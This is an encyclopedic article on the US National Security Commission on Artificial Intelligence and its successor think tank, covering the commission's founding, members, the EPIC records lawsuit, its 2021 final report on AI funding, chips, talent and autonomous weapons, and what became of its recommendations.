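# The Special Competitive Studies Project and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

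## 2018 to 2020: how the National Security Commission on AI was set up and worked

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US federal body that advised Congress and the President on artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission closed on 1 October 2021, and within days Schmidt launched a private think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue the commission's work with his money and many of its staff.

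Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. The biographical note to his essay *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022) lists him as a former executive chairman and technical adviser of Alphabet, Google's parent company. From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology, so for more than a year he led both the board and the commission. In August 2020 he told an online event that Chinese leadership in AI could bring "high-tech authoritarianism" to the world, and that private philanthropy could not replace government research money. *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020) reported the remarks and added that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and held a large stake in Alphabet.

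Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines and software that do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face or planning a route. In the law that created the commission, Congress gave five definitions of AI, most of which Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces. One covers any system that works in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that improves as it learns from data. The others cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning; systems built to think or act like a person; techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task; and systems built to act rationally towards a goal. The definitions overlap, and together they are broad enough to include both a spam filter and a drone that picks its own targets. None of them mentions artificial general intelligence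 (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. SCSP later proposed a national programme to build AGI.

### The founding statute

American officials were already uneasy about Chinese progress in AI when, in July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Pentagon also had a difficulty at home, because much of the best AI research took place in commercial companies that had done little defence work, and some of their employees did not want to do any. In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June Google said it would let the contract lapse.

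Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee, introduced a bill for a commission on 20 March 2018. ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) lists eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) described military competitors such as China as already embracing machine learning. According to Federal Times' *New bill would prepare US for artificial intelligence threat* (2018), the bill's aims also included AI investment, shared data standards and discussion of the ethical questions.

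Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, followed with the Senate version on 9 May. In the announcement from Cortez Masto's office, *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances* (2018), she spoke of staying ahead of "countries like China" while building guardrails for the government's own use of AI. Ernst also named Russia.

Neither bill had to pass on its own. Every year Congress enacts a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Because Congress treats the NDAA as a bill it must pass, members attach many smaller measures to it. Stefanik, whom the American Institute of Physics called the key lawmaker behind the provision, got the commission into the act for fiscal year 2019. The House approved the final text by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10 (Congressional Research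 Service, *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)*, 2019), and President Trump signed it on 13 August 2018.

The National Security Commission on AI was a statutory commission, a temporary advisory body that Congress creates by law. Such a commission has a mandate and a deadline, and it must open its records unless Congress exempts it. It studies a question and makes recommendations, but it has no power to make rules.

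Section 1051 of the act required the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of ..." for the country's national security and defence needs. It listed nine subjects for review, including competitiveness, talent, data standards, ethics, and the risks of military AI under the laws of war. The U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) had proposed a broader mandate. It covered "national and economic security" and listed thirteen subjects, including displaced workers, intellectual-property theft, police use of AI and the protection of private data. It would also have guaranteed commissioners the right to publish dissenting opinions.

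Congress gave the commission $10 million from the defence budget and an end date of October 2020. Congress wanted an initial report within 180 days and fuller reports in August 2019 and August 2020. C4ISRNET, in *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), called the job "several tall orders" and noted that national security specialists had been discussing most of its topics for months or years.

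### Fifteen members

Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one, HSToday reported. In both the House and the Senate, the chair and the senior minority member of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees each chose one commissioner, so the two parties had equal shares of the congressional appointments. The appointments were due on 13 November 2018. The Pentagon would not comment on the membership at the time, and Inside Defense worked out the names from congressional records.

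The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research group that later sued the commission, published this list of members as of December 2019.

| Employer or background | Member |
|---|---|
| Google | Andrew Moore, head of Google Cloud AI |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs |
| Amazon Web Services | Andy Jassy, chief executive |
| Oracle | Safra Catz, chief executive |
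| In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed technology investor | Chris Darby, chief executive |
| Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Gilman Louie, partner |
| Cypress International, a defence consultancy | Katharina McFarland, consultant and former assistant secretary of defense |
| SRI International, a non-profit research institute | William Mark, division director |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Caltech | Steve Chien, AI group supervisor |
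| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Ken Ford, chief executive |
| Dakota State University | José-Marie Griffiths, president |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Jason Matheny, director |
| Open Society Foundations | Mignon Clyburn, fellow and former communications regulator |
| Former Deputy Secretary of Defense | Robert Work, vice chair |
| Former head of Google and Alphabet | Eric Schmidt, chair |

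Four of the commission's fifteen members were sitting executives at Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. Counting Schmidt would make five. EPIC's description of the commission as "dominated" by large technology firms overstates their numbers, but the four executives kept their jobs at companies that sold commercial AI while serving on a commission whose task included advising the government on how to adopt it. The dispute over Schmidt's own holdings lasted longer.

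### Briefings, working groups and the interim report

The commission first met on 11 March 2019, a month after its initial report was due. A full-time staff under Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, did the daily work. The full commission met about every two months, and its four working groups met every month. The commissioners added special projects on three questions that cut across the groups, including the ethical use of AI. Agencies, companies and academics briefed them, sometimes on classified matters. The commissioners had heard more than 100 briefings by September 2019 and more than 200 by November.

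All of this happened in private. EPIC counted five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 without advance public notice, and later described the briefings as "more than two hundred secret meetings". That description is loose, since a classified briefing could not have been public under any rule. EPIC's complaint about the ordinary meetings was sounder, because the commission published no agendas or minutes for them.

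The initial report came out in the summer of 2019, about half a year late, and was four pages long. EPIC objected that it left out privacy, as well as the military risks of AI, which Congress had told the commission to study.

The interim report of 4 November 2019 set out 27 initial judgements on which the commissioners would base the rest of their work. It grouped their plans into five lines of effort: investing in research, applying AI to national security missions, recruiting and training talent, protecting American technological advantages, and organising cooperation with other countries.

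They also agreed on seven principles. Leadership in AI was a national security priority, and adopting AI for national security was urgent. Government officials and company leaders shared responsibility for the safety of the American people. The country had to train its own AI talent and keep attracting the best from abroad. Measures against foreign threats had to respect free enterprise, free inquiry and the free flow of ideas. Everyone wanted safe and reliable AI systems, and knew the technology could not yet provide them. American use of AI had to reflect American values, including the rule of law.

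Few people in Washington would have disagreed with any of these. The fifth is in tension with the first, because keeping a lead over China may mean restricting the flow of people and ideas that produced it, and the interim report put off resolving this. Some passages were more pointed, including a footnote that sharply criticised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. EPIC also objected to a call for greater "government access to data on Americans".

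In December 2019 Congress used the next NDAA to extend the commission by a year, to October 2021, and moved the deadline for the final report to March 2021. The commissioners then decided to issue recommendations every quarter, starting in March 2020, rather than save them for the end. They cited the federal budget calendar and "the pace of AI development", according to *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020).

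Timing mattered because committees in Congress draft the NDAA in the spring and summer. A proposal that reached them in March could become law by the end of the same year. One held for the final report in March 2021 would have had to wait for the next cycle, with the commission about to dissolve. The second set of recommendations, in July 2020, contained 35 proposed actions for Congress and the executive branch. The commissioners also published advice outside the quarterly schedule, including a May 2020 paper on digital contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic that asked for explicit user consent and limits on the data such tools collect.

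### The records lawsuit

EPIC began asking for the commission's papers before the commissioners had met, relying on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their documents available without waiting for a request.

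On 22 February 2019 EPIC asked the Department of Defense for the commission's overdue initial report, its working papers and access to its meetings. The department acknowledged the request six days later but declined to expedite it. On 11 September EPIC asked the commission directly. The commission confirmed receipt but took no further action, and on 27 September EPIC sued the commission, Schmidt and the department.

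Judge Trevor McFadden refused in October to order immediate release, because EPIC had not shown that delay would cause it irreparable harm. The hearing established that the commission had no process for answering FOIA requests. EPIC's request was the first it had received.

The government then argued that FOIA did not apply to the commission because it was not an "agency". It cited court decisions that exempt White House offices from FOIA when their only function is to advise the President. The government argued that the commission was also purely advisory, and that treating it as part of the executive branch would raise a separation-of-powers problem because members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners.

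McFadden rejected this argument on 3 December 2019 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had put the commission in the same category in the 2019 NDAA. Another section of that act created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, on cyber security, and expressly exempted it from FOIA. Congress therefore knew how to write an exemption, he reasoned, but had not written one for the AI commission. He considered the White House decisions irrelevant because they protect the President's daily work from intrusion, and the government itself had stressed the commission's distance from the President.

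The commission handed over its first 105 pages in late January 2020. On 31 January the government sought to dismiss the other half of the case, the FACA claims, in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims* (2020). It now relied on the ruling it had just lost, arguing that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. It added that two sets of disclosure duties would be wasteful and contradictory. As a fallback, it argued that the commissioners were "permanent part-time" federal employees, since FACA exempts committees made up entirely of such people.

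On 1 June 2020 McFadden ruled against the government again. His second opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) relies on federal law having more than one definition of "agency". The older, narrower definition, which FACA shares with the Administrative Procedure Act, requires substantial independent authority, such as the power to make binding decisions. The commission could only review and recommend, and nothing suggested that it could compel testimony. FOIA's definition has been broader since 1974. The commission was therefore an agency under FOIA alone, and McFadden found no precedent that prevented such a body from also being an advisory committee. He had remarked in December that the commission might also meet the narrower definition, but he now set that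 remark aside as unnecessary to the earlier decision.

McFadden rejected the fallback argument based on the plain language of the law. Congress had called the commission a "temporary organization" and appointed its members for the life of the body, which made them temporary employees. He also thought they were intermittent workers rather than part-time ones, because they all had other jobs and met irregularly. In response to the concern about a double burden, he pointed out that federal prosecutors already manage several overlapping sets of disclosure rules in criminal cases.

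McFadden did dismiss EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the commission did not meet that act's definition of an agency. This changed little, since he found EPIC entitled to writs of mandamus, court orders compelling officials to perform a legal duty. The commission had to give timely notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available for inspection and copying.

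The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, by live stream. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported that the commissioners voted unanimously for their second set of recommendations. More public meetings followed, up to the one on 1 March 2021 at which the commissioners approved the final report. The FOIA part of the case produced thousands of pages, after McFadden ordered the commission in March 2020 to process 800 a month. The pages included working-group papers and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore, and they showed that Schmidt's ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long. EPIC drew attention to an internal report on Chinese surveillance that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The report is unattributed and also calls the consequences of China's practice "draconian",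 so it is poor evidence of what the commissioners believed.

Outsiders could not watch the commission's meetings until after it had sent Congress its interim report and first quarterly recommendations. The commission invited public comments in May 2020, shortly before the second ruling, and EPIC asked for binding legal limits on the government's use of AI. The final report proposed risk assessments and other safeguards but no such limits. EPIC and the government settled EPIC's claim for legal fees in July 2021, and the court closed the case on 7 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). The commission ended less than three months later.

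## March 2021: what the commission's final report argued

The commissioners approved their final report on 1 March 2021 and sent it to Congress and President Biden. NSCAI's *The Final Report* is 756 pages long and consists of sixteen chapters of argument, "Blueprints for Action" with detailed steps for each agency, and appendices. The appendices include a table of costs and, for many of its proposals, draft legislation that congressional aides could copy. The blueprint for the ninth chapter, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), includes a draft executive order. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, counted more than 60 recommendations, with a total cost above $200 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2032.

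### Three premises and a conclusion

The commissioners argued that AI is a general source of power, useful in almost any civilian or military activity. They thought China could overtake the United States as the leading AI country within a decade, and that the American government was unprepared. They concluded that the government had to spend far more on AI and reorganise itself to use it.

The commissioners supported the claim about power mostly by reasoning about what AI does. In NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* they argued that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field. They described AI with Thomas Edison's phrase for electricity, "a field of fields". Their examples gave the claim less support. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, mentioned scientific advances in biology,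 medicine and astrophysics, and disinformation campaigns in which hostile states already used AI. The commissioners conceded that AI-enabled attacks had so far been limited, but predicted more by calling them "the tip of the iceberg".

The commissioners offered more evidence about China. The report's ninth chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, lists Chinese companies' advances in facial recognition and in software that handles human language, the 5G networks they were building around the world, their large investments in start-ups, and their many respected research papers. Chinese ministries, universities and companies were also following official AI plans. The commissioners acknowledged that the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, but thought the gap was closing quickly. Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader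 in some applications".

The ten-year estimate was the commissioners' judgement, conditional on current trends continuing. They also wrote that China's progress would not worry them as a security matter if the country were not run by an authoritarian party that threatened American interests. Their case therefore depended on a view of China's intentions as well as its technology. Later critics called the race itself a constructed story.

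The evidence that the American government was unprepared is the strongest of the three. By the commissioners' figures, federal spending on research and development had fallen from a peak above 2% of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7% in 2018. Officials talked about a global competition for talent while the government tightened visas for highly skilled workers. Several White House councils shared responsibility for technology, but none was in charge. American companies no longer manufactured the most advanced chips. Schmidt and Work added that the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated by slow progress, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI. Some of them ran companies that sold AI to the government, so their frustration is weaker evidence than the budget figures.

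Schmidt and Work based their case for acting at once on Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. They dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy" in advance and recalled that President Eisenhower had committed $10 billion to the interstate highways in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars. The commissioners wanted the government to lead a process in which companies and universities would also have a large part, and denied wanting a "state-directed economy" or a five-year plan.

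The conclusion also assumes that federal money and coordination would strongly influence who led. The commissioners defended this assumption mainly with Cold War history. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress put large sums into the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and passed the National Defense Education Act to train scientists and linguists. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021) credits the education act with helping to win the space race, and notes that college enrolment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. The post-war baby boom reached college age in the same decade, so the act can account for only part of that rise.

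### "Defending America in the AI Era"

The first half of the report covers threats to the United States and the government's own use of AI. The commissioners' main argument there is that people working without AI would be unable to keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, so a country that declined to use AI in its defence would be inviting disaster.

The commission proposed a task force and a round-the-clock operations centre to counter foreign disinformation. It also called for cyber defences that use AI and a much higher priority for biosecurity. It warned that adversaries were collecting data on Americans' beliefs, behaviour and biology to manipulate or coerce individuals, so it wanted officials who screen foreign investments to consider what personal data a buyer would get.

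The commission wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant shared digital infrastructure, staff who understood software, faster purchasing, and a design for a network linking all the services. It also meant giving up weapons poorly suited to AI-enabled warfare to pay for new ones. The commissioners expected intelligence work to benefit from AI more than any other national security mission. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* highlighted one of their more ambitious goals, which was for intelligence agencies to try to fully automate many tasks by 2030.

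Schmidt and Work considered the shortage of skilled people the biggest single obstacle to all of this. The commission proposed three new bodies to address it:

- A US Digital Service Academy would train current and future government employees. Schmidt and Work wanted it to be as serious about technologists as the country is about military officers.
- A civilian National Digital Reserve Corps would recruit industry experts, academics and recent graduates.
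- A Digital Corps would organise the technologists already in government, on the model of the Army Medical Corps.

NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists an initial appropriation of $40 million for the academy and $16 million a year for the reserve. Both sums are small by the report's standards and much less than the commission wanted for research.

### "Winning the Technology Competition"

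The second half of the report begins with the White House, where the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy each handled part of technology policy. When they disagreed, only the President or Vice President could settle it. The commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President and run day to day by a new assistant to the President. It would leave the existing councils in place, reconcile their competing priorities and write a national technology strategy. The new council would cost $2 million a year.

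The commissioners wanted to give a green card, which grants permanent residence, to every foreign student who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. Graduates would need a job offer in one of those fields, and the FBI and intelligence agencies would vet them. These green cards would not count towards the yearly limits. The commissioners also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards, from 140,000 a year to 280,000. Fewer than half of the existing cards went to workers, and the rest went to their family members.

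The commissioners said openly that they wanted to deprive rival countries of talent as well as attract it to the United States, and they hoped that doing so would "force China into a dilemma". For American students, they proposed a second National Defense Education Act, which would fund 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral positions over five years.

The commission proposed a national research computing resource to help university researchers, few of whom could afford the computing power that the largest AI projects needed. In NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the commissioners complained that companies were hiring away professors and graduate students. They wanted to give researchers shared access to cloud computing, large public datasets and test sites. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed two months before the report,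 had already set up a task force to plan part of this. The commission wanted $30 million a year to carry out the plan.

The same blueprint lists research areas that private investors might neglect. One is "Toward more general AI", which covers common sense, learning without supervision, and applying knowledge from one task to another. The commission did not propose a dedicated programme to build AGI.

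The chapters on chips came closest to a strategy of denial. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics, with each generation being one step in shrinking a chip's components. They also wanted several sources of advanced chips on American soil. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, 110 miles from China across the Taiwan Strait, produced the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. At the launch, Work said the country was "110 miles away from going two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind", a remark reproduced by the consultancy WestExec. Schmidt and Work put the cost of rebuilding American production at "perhaps $35 billion". The chip items in the cost table add up to $34 billion over several years, with $15 billion for manufacturing grants and the rest for research, packaging and a national technology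 centre.

To preserve the lead, the commissioners proposed export controls on the equipment used to make advanced chips. Such controls ban sales abroad or require a license for them. The commissioners asked the United States to coordinate the controls with allies. Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, make this equipment, so if only the United States imposed controls, China could buy it elsewhere. Controls also reduce American firms' sales, which the commissioners listed among the problems a national strategy would have to solve.

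The commission's 2019 interim report left open how to protect an American lead without closing off the exchange of people and ideas. The final report recommended "targeted disentanglement", in which Washington would cut ties with China in a few key sectors while trade and joint research otherwise continued. The commissioners also proposed a high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology, including possible cooperation on climate change. This position is more moderate than the report's language of winning suggests, though it leaves officials to decide which sectors count as key.

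### How much money

The commission recommended that the government double its spending on AI research outside defence every year from 2022, until it reached $32 billion a year. It also proposed a National Technology Foundation, a new agency with its own budget that would turn science into usable technology.

| Fiscal year | AI research outside defence | National Technology Foundation |
|---|---|---|
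| 2022 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $20 billion |

The figures for AI research double each year, so spending in 2026 would be sixteen times that of 2022 and more than half of the five-year total of $62 billion. The blueprint gives the baseline as $1 billion in fiscal year 2020. Doubling every year from then would have reached $32 billion in 2025, a year earlier than under the plan.

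The two columns overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The foundation would have funded some of the AI research, along with seven other fields, including biotechnology and quantum computing. This is why its budget could exceed the total for AI research in 2023 and 2024.

Schmidt and Work used a different number in their letter. They called "the $40 billion we recommend to expand and democratize federal AI R&D" a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They did not itemise the $40 billion, which Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, took to mean additional spending every year. It most likely combines the $32 billion for research outside defence with the $8 billion a year that the commission wanted for defence AI research. If so, it is the yearly level that the government would reach by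 2026, and not all of it would be new money. Peterson put existing defence AI research at about $1.5 billion a year, and the government was already spending at least another $1 billion on civilian AI research.

Even a much smaller increase would have been a large change. Peterson noted that the National AI Initiative Act's target was only a little more than $1 billion that year across three civilian agencies, with modest rises afterwards. Congress never followed the doubling plan. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts government spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of the commission's target for that year, and private investment in American AI at more than $109 billion in 2024.

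### Testing and "justified confidence"

The commissioners took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and calls for stronger grounds when people depend more heavily on a system. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* leaves officials to judge how much confidence in a machine is enough in the given circumstances. Software that picks out targets would need a different level of confidence than software that sorts invoices.

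The commissioners described several ways AI systems fail. A system may raise false alarms or miss what it should detect. It may work well in familiar conditions but break down at the limits of its competence, which engineers often cannot identify in advance. An attacker may deceive it, or it may treat groups of people unfairly. Its users can also trust it too much or too little. They admitted that scientists understood less about why, when and how AI systems fail than about the limits of other systems.

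The commission concluded that the government's existing testing methods were inadequate and that "an entirely new type" of testing was necessary. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, quoted this passage in *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023). The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to test systems continuously, including after deployment, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to supply and update the measures. They also wanted systems to check their own inputs and record what they do, and every department critical to national security to have a full-time senior official for responsible AI. Only the Pentagon had one in 2021, and staff elsewhere did the job part-time as volunteers.

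These proposals are specific, and an agency could have started on most of them immediately. The commissioners justified them largely as a way to get AI into use. If systems failed in unpredictable ways, they wrote, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them. This was a shrewd argument to put to the Pentagon, but it is weaker when a system is useful to its operators and the people it harms have no say in its use.

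### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of NSCAI's final report, argues that the United States should state publicly that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and should seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This was already American policy, but a public pledge could reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack launched by a machine, and so reduce their incentive to automate their own forces. No one could verify such pledges, but the commissioners thought they could still have a calming effect. They had reason to worry about both countries, since Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate a launch decision, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that Beijing would make the commitment. AI could still help with early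 warning, for example by catching false alarms.

The commissioners were much more permissive about other weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The commissioners judged that such weapons could comply with the laws of war if engineers had properly designed and tested them and a human commander had authorised their use. Once a person had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could carry it out without approval for every step. How often it should stop for human approval would depend on its surroundings, with more stops in a city, where conditions change quickly, than under water or in space.

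The commission also expected a humanitarian benefit. It cited a study that attributed about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. Better recognition software might prevent some such incidents. The figure indicates how much room there was for improvement, but it is not evidence that AI would achieve it.

Campaigners disagreed with the whole approach and wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, which they argued no one could trust to obey the laws of war. JURIST's *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons* (2021) reported that the commissioners discussed the question in public in January, after releasing a draft. The commissioners did not change their position.

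The commission gave three reasons for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons. Countries had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. A treaty would be impossible to verify, because inspectors would have to read the code inside other countries' weapons. Russia and China would probably ignore it, while the United States and its allies would obey. The commission added that no country with an American mutual defence agreement had supported a ban by March 2021, and that allies who joined one might find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

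Verification is the most serious of these difficulties, because the same weapon might be autonomous or not depending on its software. Yet the commissioners applied this test inconsistently, since they supported a nuclear pledge that nobody could verify either. They seem to have treated the two differently because the pledge would commit the United States to something it already did, whereas a ban would take away weapons it wanted. The argument from Russian and Chinese bad faith is also weaker than it sounds. The commissioners had "little evidence" that either country reviewed its weapons as carefully as the Pentagon, but they also said that both countries kept their procedures secret.

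The commission's confidence in the Pentagon's procedures is hard to reconcile with the rest of its report. In Chapter 4, the commission judged that existing procedures were "capable of ensuring" safe and reliable autonomous weapons. It pointed to legal reviews and to a 2012 directive that requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before deployment. In Chapter 7, it wrote that traditional testing could not provide the necessary assurance for AI. These judgments can both be true if the approval process stops every weapon that engineers do not yet know how to test, but the senior officials depend on test results to decide.

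Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* raised a related objection, faulting the commission for not exploring the dangers to civilians and international law in more depth. The commissioners had identified system failures, unforeseen interactions and the speed of combat as causes of accidental escalation between states. These also make an autonomous weapon unpredictable for civilians nearby, and its user does not choose the specific target. The commission's answer was that a person remained accountable for the attack, and that requiring approval for every step could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. This explains who would bear the blame but does little to show that the weapon would behave as the commander expected.

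Arms control experts had more success on escalation. At a meeting in November 2020, they told the commission's representatives that commanders who relied on AI in a fast-moving battle might escalate, perhaps to nuclear use, before anyone understood what was happening. They asked for human control of nuclear decisions, automatic "tripwires" to stop a system from escalating without human approval, and talks with Russia and China. Klare (2021) found in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that the commission had adopted all three in some form. The commission also proposed setting standards for autonomous weapons with allies and researching both verification and features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming the weapons. This left room for narrower agreements once someone had found a way to check compliance.

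Klare still saw a "Cold War character" in the way the commissioners treated AI as decisive in future wars. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* made the same complaint in its headline. It said the national media had paid little attention to the report, while senior officials in both parties admired it because it supported what they already believed about China.

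### Civil liberties and enforceable rights

The commissioners presented privacy and civil liberties as part of the contest with China, whose use of AI for surveillance Schmidt and Work called "a chilling precedent". They wanted American agencies to disclose more about their use of AI, build privacy and fairness into their systems, and give people affected by AI-assisted decisions due process and a way to seek redress. They also recommended audits, a review mechanism for the most sensitive systems, and a task force to examine new concerns about privacy and civil rights. The cost table includes $1.2 million a year for independent testing of national security systems that could affect Americans. *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gave the protection of privacy and civil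 liberties the same prominence as competition and conflict.

EPIC, the privacy group that had sued for the commission's records, objected in an essay called "Playing both sides" that the commission had put investment ahead of enforceable rights. The commissioners argued that the country needed both, since the public would accept government AI only if it had good reason to trust it. The proposals support much of EPIC's criticism. The commissioners recommended exact yearly sums for Congress to spend on research, but for most safeguards they asked agencies to write policies, appoint officials and review their own systems. Appeals and grievance procedures could help people after a bad decision, but how much would depend on rules the agencies had yet to write.

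Defense One (2021) pointed out that the United States had no national privacy law to back up the commission's goals. Members of Congress disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that broke it. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey wanted a moratorium on government use of facial recognition. The Department of Homeland Security was moving ahead with a system to collect biometric data from all non-citizens who entered or left the country.

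## What became of the recommendations, 2020 to 2026

The commission could only advise, so each proposal depended on Congress to pass a law or provide money, or on an agency to act. The first Trump, Biden and second Trump administrations have all had the chance to act on them. Twelve of the larger proposals fared as follows.

| Proposal | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence by 2026 | Not met | Spending was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 |
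| National computing resource for AI researchers | Partly adopted | Task force in 2021, pilot from January 2024, search for a permanent operator from 2025 |
| National Technology Foundation | Partly adopted | The National Science Foundation opened a technology directorate in 2022 |
| Head of the Pentagon's AI centre reports to the Secretary of Defense | Partly adopted, then undone | Reported to the deputy secretary from 2021; the successor office moved down a level in August 2025 |
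| Grants for chip factories | Adopted | CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 |
| Controls on chip-making equipment, coordinated with allies | Adopted | American rules in October 2022, Japanese and Dutch rules in 2023 |
| Public statement that only people may authorise nuclear use | Adopted | American policy document in 2022, joint affirmation with China in 2024 |
| Full-time senior officials for responsible AI | Partly adopted | Agencies have had to name chief AI officers since 2024, often as a second job |
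| Digital Service Academy | Partly adopted at most | No academy, but a Pentagon scholarship programme from December 2022 |
| National Digital Reserve Corps | Not adopted | Bills in 2021 and 2023 did not pass |
| Green cards for foreign science and engineering doctorates | Not adopted | The House passed a version in 2022, and negotiators dropped it |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Not adopted | Presidents kept the existing councils and added advisers |

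The commission's recommendations on chips fared best, but many others were also calling for action on chips. Most of the recommendations that failed outright would have changed immigration law, reorganized the White House or committed Congress to spending very large sums every year.

### The defence acts for fiscal 2021 and 2022

Much of what the commission counted as success came before its final report. NSCAI published its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), with a funding table and an appendix of draft legislation, in time for the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. Congress passed the act in December 2020 and overrode President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. In *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI*, the lawyers Tiedrich, Farchadi and Lauber (2021) called the act the most substantial federal legislation on AI up to then.

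The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in the act. WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) gives two examples. Congress told the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from technology companies, and it raised the standing of the director of the Joint AI Center, the office then responsible for spreading the use of AI in the armed forces.

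The same act contained the National AI Initiative Act, which created structures to coordinate civilian AI research across the government. The White House opened a National AI Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, eight days before Trump left office (Davis Wright Tremaine, *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development*, 2021).

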